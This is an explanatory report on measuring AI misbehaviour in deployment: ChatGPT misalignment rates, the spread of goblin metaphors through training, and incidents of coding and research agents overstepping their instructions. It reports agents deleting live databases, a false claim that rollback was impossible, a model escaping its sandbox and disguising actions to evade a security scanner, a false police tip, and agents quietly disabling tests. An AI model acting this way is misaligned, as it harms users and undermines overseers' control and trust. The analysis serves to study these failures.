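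The old WildChat conversations were a useful substitute for recent ChatGPT data. In the main study, forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent data. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. Given two models, forecasts made with WildChat identified the one with the lower real rate 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

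Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories they considered closest to agentic work: lying about tools, fabricated facts, misrepresented completion, concealed uncertainty, claimed background work and calculator hacking. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all misalignment categories. But the six were also harder to predict by a separate statistical measure.

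This suggests that these failures depend more on the kind of conversation than the others do. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, about two-thirds with no more than two user messages, and includes very little tool use. If the failures were equally common in all kinds of requests, replacing ChatGPT's traffic with WildChat's should have made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated environment can also differ from the real one, especially when tools are involved.

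OpenAI's tests on coding work also suggest that the rate of misalignment depends on the setting. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged minor misalignment, such as overstated confidence or success, in 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are more than ten times the total of about 1% for ChatGPT. This ratio is only a rough indication, because the monitor, models and categories were different and a coding task gives an agent many more opportunities to go wrong than a chat reply does.

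### The rarest failure a sample can reveal

Even 700,000 conversations are too few to reveal some failures. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect a new kind of misbehavior if the sample contained at least ten cases. They then calculated how common the behavior had to be for the sample to almost certainly contain that many.

Let N be the number of replies and p the true rate, so that the expected number of cases is λ = Np. For a rare behavior, the probability of exactly k cases is approximately

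e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

Adding this up for k from 0 to 9 gives the chance of seeing fewer than ten cases. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of falling short. The sum reaches 0.5% when λ is about 20. The required rate is therefore

p = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

or about 1 in 35,000 replies. Rarer behaviors soon become hard to find.

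| True rate | Expected cases in 700,000 replies | Chance of at least ten | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 99.5% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.7 | Almost 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | Almost 0 | 93% |

The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. This is good evidence against new failures above the 0.003% threshold, if the search works as well as assumed. The main reason to assume so is that the search could find calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

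Measuring a known behavior takes fewer cases than discovering a new one, because the grader already has a description of what to look for. OpenAI puts the practical lower limit for measurement at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which would be three or four cases in the GPT-5.4 sample.

A failure can fall below these limits and still be severe for the people it affects. If a model fails in 10% of replies in a slice of traffic that makes up 1 in 10,000 replies, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, and the sample would probably contain fewer than ten cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that occurred once in 10 million replies would happen 50 times a week even if each user received only one reply a week.

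Random samples would have to be very large to catch rare failures. For a 95% chance of including at least one failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, OpenAI would need to sample about 30 million replies. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This requires a good guess about which conversations those are, and it could still miss a failure with an unexpected trigger.

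### Filters, graders and readable reasoning

The samples leave out some of the traffic where failures may be most common. They exclude users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API or its coding agent, Codex. So the study can't measure how often ChatGPT misreads an uploaded document and claims to have read it all, or how often a coding agent fakes a passing test result. It also covers only the reasoning models, although many people use ChatGPT without them.

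False alarms are a particular problem when a behavior is rare. If the grader for lying about tools wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless replies, it would produce about 50 false alarms per 100,000 replies, which would account for most of GPT-5.2's measured rate of 65.0. OpenAI had checked the graders for its earlier system cards, but they are not equally reliable. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that the grader for fabricated facts, the category with the highest rate in the table, has lower precision than the others. OpenAI also suspected that false alarms explained some of the increases forecast for GPT-5.5. thezvi replied that a company has to assume the worst until it has investigated such flaws.

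Most of the misalignment categories also depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to fabricate less, even if its answers were no more truthful.

This has become a more practical concern since the study. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also reported that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Astra performed better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so its behavior may well have improved. But if its measured rate of fabricated facts in ChatGPT were lower than GPT-5.4's, some of the difference could come from less revealing reasoning.

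Outside researchers usually can't read the full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubts in its chain of thought.

### Comparisons with other developers

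No other developer appears to have published rates for the same categories in its own traffic. The closest comparison is another experiment by Sheahan and Carroll, who gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of categories.

The resulting ranking closely matched published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations designed to draw out serious misbehavior. For the 11 models in both rankings, both methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because the WildChat prompts are mostly mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects behavior in dangerous situations, or that common faults such as overconfidence may largely determine Petri's scores as well. They don't know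 which explanation is right.

An OpenAI judge may also score other OpenAI models too favorably, since the same company's policies shaped them. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The experiment called the models through their APIs, so it didn't include the system prompts and tools of products such as Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic's analysis of requests for personal guidance uses real conversations with Claude and has the breakdown by topic that OpenAI's study lacks. But it measured only sycophancy, so it can't show whether Claude lies about its tools more or less often than ChatGPT.

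## The spread of goblin metaphors through the GPT-5 models

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI didn't want this, and the models could write well without it, so it counts as misaligned behavior, though a mostly harmless kind.

The case is useful because developers rarely publish this much about a failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports the share of goblin mentions that came from a single personality setting and describes how the habit spread to other conversations. The mentions are also easy to count, because a word search finds them and no model has to grade the replies.

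### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

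GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in goblin mentions in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from and found that they were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It retired the personality in mid-March, and mentions in the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 dropped.

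OpenAI also removed the reward signal that had favored the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and creature mentions rose again even though that model never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the mentions as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added a line to the agent's instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line, which bans mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban for users who liked the goblins.

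### Nerdy's share of the mentions

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The rate ratio is therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. The table illustrates this ratio using an invented total of 300 mentions in 100,000 responses.

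| | Responses | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| Everything else | 97,500 | 100 | About 1 |
| All responses | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |

This failure was sharply concentrated by the usual standard, but a third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. If every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and seen goblins as rarely as other users did, the total would have fallen from 300 mentions to about 103. Retiring the personality could therefore remove about two-thirds of the mentions at once.

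The ratio is based on all mentions of the word, including legitimate ones in ChatGPT's answers to questions about folklore or fantasy games. If half of the mentions outside Nerdy were legitimate, and legitimate mentions were equally common in Nerdy responses, the ratio for unwanted mentions would be about 155. But people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more than others do, which would make the true ratio lower.

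Some of the difference also came from the personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Almost any model might mention goblins more often under that instruction. Giving the same prompt to an older model would show how much of the difference came from the prompt rather than training.

### How the habit left its setting

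OpenAI traced the goblin metaphors to a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher. Because the compared outputs came from the same task, questions about fantasy games can't explain the result. The percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

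The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI also tracked the words in training samples without the prompt, and mentions there rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 20 to 80 per 1,000 Nerdy responses, the same fourfold increase would take other responses from about 0.25 to 1 per 1,000. A failure can therefore be far more common in one setting and still grow by a similar proportion in others, as the goblin mentions did.

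This kind of transfer is not very surprising, because the same network produces every reply. An update that makes goblins more likely after the Nerdy prompt changes parts of the network that the model also uses for other prompts. The model would learn to keep goblins out of other conversations only if training discouraged them there.

The metaphors could also spread through the reuse of model outputs. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example responses, often draws on the outputs of earlier models. OpenAI found many responses with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such examples becomes more likely to mention creatures, and its outputs may then be used in the next round of training.

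This could explain how GPT-5.5 picked up a habit that came from a personality it never had. But OpenAI had not yet identified the faulty reward when GPT-5.5 started training, so the model may have received that reward too. The published evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

### Objections to OpenAI's account

Some readers objected that OpenAI had not explained where the goblins originally came from. One suggested that the source was a popular blog post by Simon Willison calling GPT-5 a "research goblin". The reader dropped the idea after learning that people had noticed goblin mentions in April 2025, months before the post and before any GPT-5 model was available. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

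The Nerdy reward could have made the habit much more common even if the habit started earlier. An earlier start suggests that the reward amplified an existing tendency instead of creating one. It is also unclear how much of the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 was due to Nerdy, because the breakdown by personality came from the later investigation.

The reward comparison also has a weakness, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness instead. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical responses and scoring both versions. Some other influence could also have raised mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would settle that, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. Its explanation is still the most plausible one available,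 mainly because the reward that favored creatures was used for the same setting where they were most common.

Commenters also called the fix superficial. This is a fair criticism of the line in Codex's instructions, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, but removing the reward should do more.

The effect of filtering the training data is harder to predict. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The Google DeepMind team studied a version of Gemini that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning and had unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both traits came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training examples. Having a different teacher write the responses to certain small sets of prompts removed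 the traits, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. If the goblin habit behaves the same way, deleting every example that mentions a goblin might not remove it completely, because the model could still learn it from the teacher's other responses.

### Mathematical accounts of how traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe changes like this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can read off a response, the change in its average level T after a training update is

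ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the update tends to favor responses that show the trait.

For a trait that is either present or absent, such as mentioning a goblin, this simplifies to

ΔT = p(g − 1)

where p is the share of responses with the trait and g is the average value of ω among them. If 2% of responses mention goblins and an update makes those responses 1.5 times as likely on average, the share rises by one percentage point to 3%. OpenAI's finding that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt means that the combined effect of g over many updates was about the same in both settings, although p was very different. The equation also implies that a trait that no response shows can't grow, which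 fits the reports of goblins before GPT-5.1.

A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't target it. In an experiment that began in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking".

They demonstrated it by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the trained model. When they were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. A model trained without hints learned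 to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the sycophantic models could have learned to do the arithmetic instead of following hints.

Runs with the same hint accuracy could therefore end in opposite ways. The equation closely accounted for the changes in each condition, but it requires the model's probabilities before and after every update, so it can only explain changes after they have happened.

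In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

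Intuitively, a model gets less practice at a trick for one kind of task as the number of kinds grows, while a habit of working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all of them. The essay *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. One commenter on the essay added the condition that reward-seeking has to transfer between environments more easily than the model being trained can learn the skills specific to each one.

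OpenAI found a reward for goblin metaphors in only one setting. The metaphors spread because updates made in that setting also affected the model's behavior in others. A strategy rewarded in every setting would be reinforced directly in each one as well as transferring between them, so it would probably spread more widely than the goblin metaphors did.

### Transfer of harmful behavior

The same mechanisms could also produce harmful traits. In the Gemini experiments, a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another through training examples, at least in a staged test. In the arithmetic experiment, sycophancy grew under a reward that measured exactly what the researchers wanted. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in versions of o3 is a more serious example, and they suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning mainly caused it.

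But such training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the o3 findings, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically lead to reward-seeking.

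The near-equal growth inside and outside Nerdy is the part of the goblin case least likely to apply to harmful traits. Developers routinely train models against threats, bigotry and help with crimes, whereas OpenAI had no reason to train against goblins in ordinary conversations until it noticed the problem. Such training can keep a harmful trait rare in some settings and leave it intact in others, as chat-based safety training did in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. A harmful trait may therefore be more concentrated in the settings that safety training didn't cover than the goblins were in Nerdy.

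Tracing a harmful trait to its source would also be harder. OpenAI could search its traffic and training data for "goblin", but still took about four months from the first count to connect the word with the Nerdy personality. A false claim that a test passed contains no specific word to search for, so the same investigation would need a grader that was reliable in every setting it compared.

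## Agents that overstep their instructions

A user can ignore odd wording or bad advice in a chat, but an agent can do harm before anyone reads its reply, because it can delete files, submit forms and publish code. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

Incidents in which agents overstep their instructions come from three settings, which news reports often mix up. In public use, customers run a released product. In internal use, a developer's staff use a model, often before its release. In an evaluation, the developer sets tasks to measure what the model does. Only public use is ordinary deployment in the full sense. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how customers' agents behave.

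### The effect of run length

An agent may take hundreds of actions on one request, and some will fail, for example because a password doesn't work, a file is missing or the software rejects a command. Each time, the agent can stop and ask or look for another way.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle once every 50 steps and oversteps its instructions at 2% of them. The chance of at least one overstep in a run of n steps is then

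1 − 0.98^(n/50)

The chance that the agent oversteps at least once is 2% in a run of 50 steps and 33% in a run of 1,000. The agent is equally careful throughout the longer run, but it meets 20 obstacles instead of one. If it also lost track of its instructions, so that the rate per obstacle doubled to 4% in the second half of the run, the chance would be 46%. As with Bing Chat's long conversations, separating the effect of length from the effect of losing track requires comparing rates early and late in a run, in this case the rates per obstacle.

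### Public use: Replit's agent and a live database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days in July 2025 testing Replit's agent by building software with it. He was frustrated well before the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, by day 8 he had asked the agent to write an apology email, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. He still liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas.

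On day 9, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", an order to make no changes. When he asked whether it had done this without permission, it said yes and listed what it had destroyed.

In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up this answer or not known about the recovery options. If it didn't know, the statement was a very confident error. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, since a customer who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to NDTV.

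The cause of the deletion is less clear. The agent's later explanation was that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own past behavior is weak evidence, as o3's story about a clipboard glitch showed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem. Over a weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code. These changes suggest that little besides Lemkin's instruction had protected the live data.

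### Public use: PocketOS and its backups

A similar deletion in April 2026 caused more disruption. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it by sending one command to the company's cloud host, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds.

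The agent was doing routine work when it encountered mismatched credentials. In its later account, reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it had decided on its own to "fix" the mismatch. It got past the problem without asking anyone. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

PocketOS noticed quickly, because its service was down for 30 hours and some of its customers can't operate without it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the database and said that PocketOS had all of its data back.

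Railway also changed its service so that deletions made by a program can be undone for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made through its website. Railway pointed out that its system had treated the agent like any automated script with valid credentials. This explains why the damage was so large, but it doesn't excuse the agent, which could have reported the mismatch and waited.

In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that another customer's Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds that September and then apologized.

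### Internal use: OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry about two months before the report. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access, saw unwanted behavior that its tests had missed, and paused access.

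One of its two main examples took place in an internal evaluation. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour getting past its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

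OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm and arguably helped the contest. Still, OpenAI could not take back a result it had meant to keep internal, and disclosing confidential data in the same way would have been serious.

In the other example, a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to avoid triggering the scanner. It wrote openly that this was the purpose, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

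OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time doesn't work well for such a model, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. It also turned the incidents into new tests, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model further.

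OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computer it had been using was gone, began logging in to others, and tried some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out, so the low severity rating seems to depend partly on luck.

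OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the model had few users and was closely monitored.

### Evaluations and internal use: Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action on real websites and servers. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

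In the best documented case, on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled out and submitted the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

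The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). In response, Anthropic is changing Claude's training and has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that is a fairly easy test because Anthropic already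 knew about those cases.

The company called the real-world impact minimal. The tip had minimal impact mainly because of a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic.

### Blocked and ambiguous tasks

Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI uses the same word to describe its model. In nearly every case, the agent had a simple alternative that required no extra ability, which is why these cases count as misaligned behavior.

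| Case | Setting | Obstacle or ambiguity | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Public use | An order to change nothing | Ask before touching the database |
| PocketOS | Public use | Credentials that didn't match | Report the mismatch |
| Contest entry | Evaluation | Conflicting instructions and a closed sandbox | Post to Slack and mention the conflict |
| Private solutions | Internal use | A security scanner | Report the block |
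| Police tip | Evaluation or internal use | A vague task on a random page | Leave the form unsent |

The police tip fits the pattern least well, because nothing blocked Claude and the form worked as intended. An agent that stops at every error message would still have sent the tip. Claude's assignment, to make up a task and perform it, sounded harmless, but on the page Claude reached, doing so meant lying to the police.

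The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any long run contains obstacles, so an investigator who looks for one shortly before a bad action will usually find it. And an agent can bypass a restriction only where there is one, so this kind of misbehavior follows obstacles partly by definition. Counting how often agents meet an obstacle and stop would give better evidence. The contest entry offers a small comparison of this kind, since earlier models tried the same task, met the same barrier and gave up. This suggests that the obstacle alone was not enough to cause the misbehavior, and that the new model's persistence also mattered.

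*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six OpenAI models respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. It compared their behavior in safety evaluations with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the reverse of the usual worry that models behave well only when they notice a test. Staged tests may therefore overestimate how often agents overstep in real use.

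The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test probably explain part of the gap. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved its behavior, and giving it a false objective made its behavior substantially worse. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. A model that thinks the test measures whether it can finish the task has a reason to treat a warning as part of the problem it is supposed to solve.

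### Zeal, forgetting or disregard

An agent may overstep its instructions because it pushes too hard to finish its task, loses track of an instruction, or gives too little weight to a limit it has kept track of.

The best evidence for forgetting as a cause comes from OpenAI, which found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This makes sense, because an instruction given at the start of a run may be hundreds of actions old by the time it matters. But OpenAI published no figures, and it introduced the training together with the new monitor, so the improvement in real use can't be credited to either one alone.

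Forgetting can't explain the private solutions, because the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner. Forgetting only partly explains the contest entry, because whatever the model remembered about Slack, it had to work for an hour against a barrier whose purpose was clear.

The confessions in the public cases are less informative than they sound. Lemkin's question to the Replit agent already mentioned the freeze and the missing permission, so the agent could agree without having remembered either. The PocketOS agent listed its rules after Crane asked it to explain itself. This indicates that the rules were still available to it, but not that they affected its actions during the nine-second incident.

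Most of the evidence is consistent with excess zeal, and none of the agents appears to have pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It said the models were always trying to solve the assigned exercises, never hid evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. Zeal is harder to see in OpenAI's example of the model that tried other employees' computers, because OpenAI saw no good reason for the model to do so.

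An agent that wants only to finish its task can still disregard a limit, for example by knowingly evading a security scanner. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents in ordinary coding sessions that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

The most likely shared cause is training that rewards finishing tasks and gives little or no credit for stopping, which is also why models learn to special-case tests. Forgetting makes the problem worse in long runs. Repeating an instruction helps an agent that has forgotten it, but does little for one that has considered it and carried on anyway. In that case, a developer needs to reward stopping, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 to admit that a task was impossible, or enforce the limit outside the agent's control, as Replit and Railway did.

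### Published rates

None of the four companies' accounts includes an incident rate. Replit and Railway each described a single incident. OpenAI did not say how many runs its model had made before the pause. Rijo notes that Anthropic's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

Anthropic reported searching 481 million transcripts for the cybersecurity incidents. It found four, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because the search was for severe incidents, it can't be used to estimate how often an agent ignores a smaller limit.

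The best figures for real work come from Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce, who had a language model grade 8,600 coding sessions. They looked for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without permission, for example by merging code into a project's main version. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling of success |
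|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own staff | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The first rate corresponds to about 95 of the 4,990 sessions in the public collection. The 3,671 sessions from Transluce can have included at most one case, because two would have rounded to 0.1%. The observed rate in the public collection was therefore at least 70 times as high, although with so few cases at Transluce the true ratio could be much lower. The two groups used different models on different projects, and people who study misbehaving agents professionally may give clearer instructions. Nobody has established which of these differences matters, but the result suggests that an average rate for "coding agents" would describe few users.

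Anthropic reported much lower figures for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of that model's system card, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorization in less than 0.0002%. These figures may be lower mostly because they count completions, which are single outputs of the model, rather than sessions, which can contain hundreds of completions. If each completion had an independent 0.01% risk of circumvention, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include one, which is close to the rate in the public collection.

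Neither figure is broken down by whether the agent had met an obstacle, so they can't be used to compare how often agents overstep when blocked and when not blocked. If, for example, obstacles came up in 5% of steps and preceded 90% of oversteps, overstepping would be about 170 times as common at those steps as at others. The damage an overstep does depends on what the agent can access, and both publicly reported deletions became emergencies because the agents had access to live customer data.

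## How failures come to light and which ones stay hidden

Most failures become public only if somebody notices them, thinks they matter and tells other people, so the known cases are a poor sample of all the failures that occur. Jason Lemkin could report that Replit's agent had deleted his database because he could see that the data was gone, but a user who doesn't realize that a chatbot invented a source won't report it.

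### What each route selects for

In a made-up example, a chatbot threatens its user in 100 conversations and invents a source in 100,000. Every threatened user notices, and 30% of them post a screenshot. Only 5% of the users who receive an invented source find out, and 1 in 1,000 users who find out posts about it.

| | Threats | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the failure | 100 | 100,000 |
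| Users who notice it | 100 | 5,000 |
| Users who post it | 30 | 5 |

Invented sources are 1,000 times as common as threats here, but anyone judging by the posts would see six threats for every invented source.

People argued about this bias in February 2023, when Bing Chat's hostile replies were spreading. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected the most striking ones. In *AI #1*, thezvi praised it for compiling "many of the most prominent and clear examples". Such examples get selected because they are prominent and clear. One commenter objected that threats were wildly overrepresented in the collection, and guessed that most of the behavior Microsoft didn't want was inventing sources. Someone replied that threats were far more serious, and also new, since ChatGPT invented sources too but hardly ever threatened anyone. The first commenter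 answered that a false statement could hurt Microsoft more if somebody believed it, suffered a loss and sued.

Collecting threats because they are severe makes sense if the aim is to show that something went badly wrong in training, but it doesn't help estimate which kind of failure did the most harm overall. In the example above, the average threat would have to do 1,000 times as much damage as the average invented source for threats to cause the same total harm.

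Journalists also influence which failures become public. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, note that news stories favor incidents that are novel or emotive, center on a person or cause measurable harm such as a death. Incident databases are skewed the same way because they rely heavily on the news. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) classifies reports from the AI Incident Database (2026). One newspaper story can therefore end up in all three, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

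Developers have the conversation logs, so they can find failures that no user noticed. But they find mainly what they search for, and they choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published figures on Bing Chat's hostility. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery after users complained publicly. It also published an unusually detailed account of the goblins, but that failure caused little embarrassment.

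Admissions tend to come in clusters. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's servers, Anthropic and Meta reported unauthorized access by their own systems (Newport, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*). An OpenAI employee then acknowledged earlier incidents. A monthly count of admissions would show a surge that summer even if the failures had been accumulating for some time. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026). It is unclear how many involved ordinary customers.

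### 698 incidents posted on X

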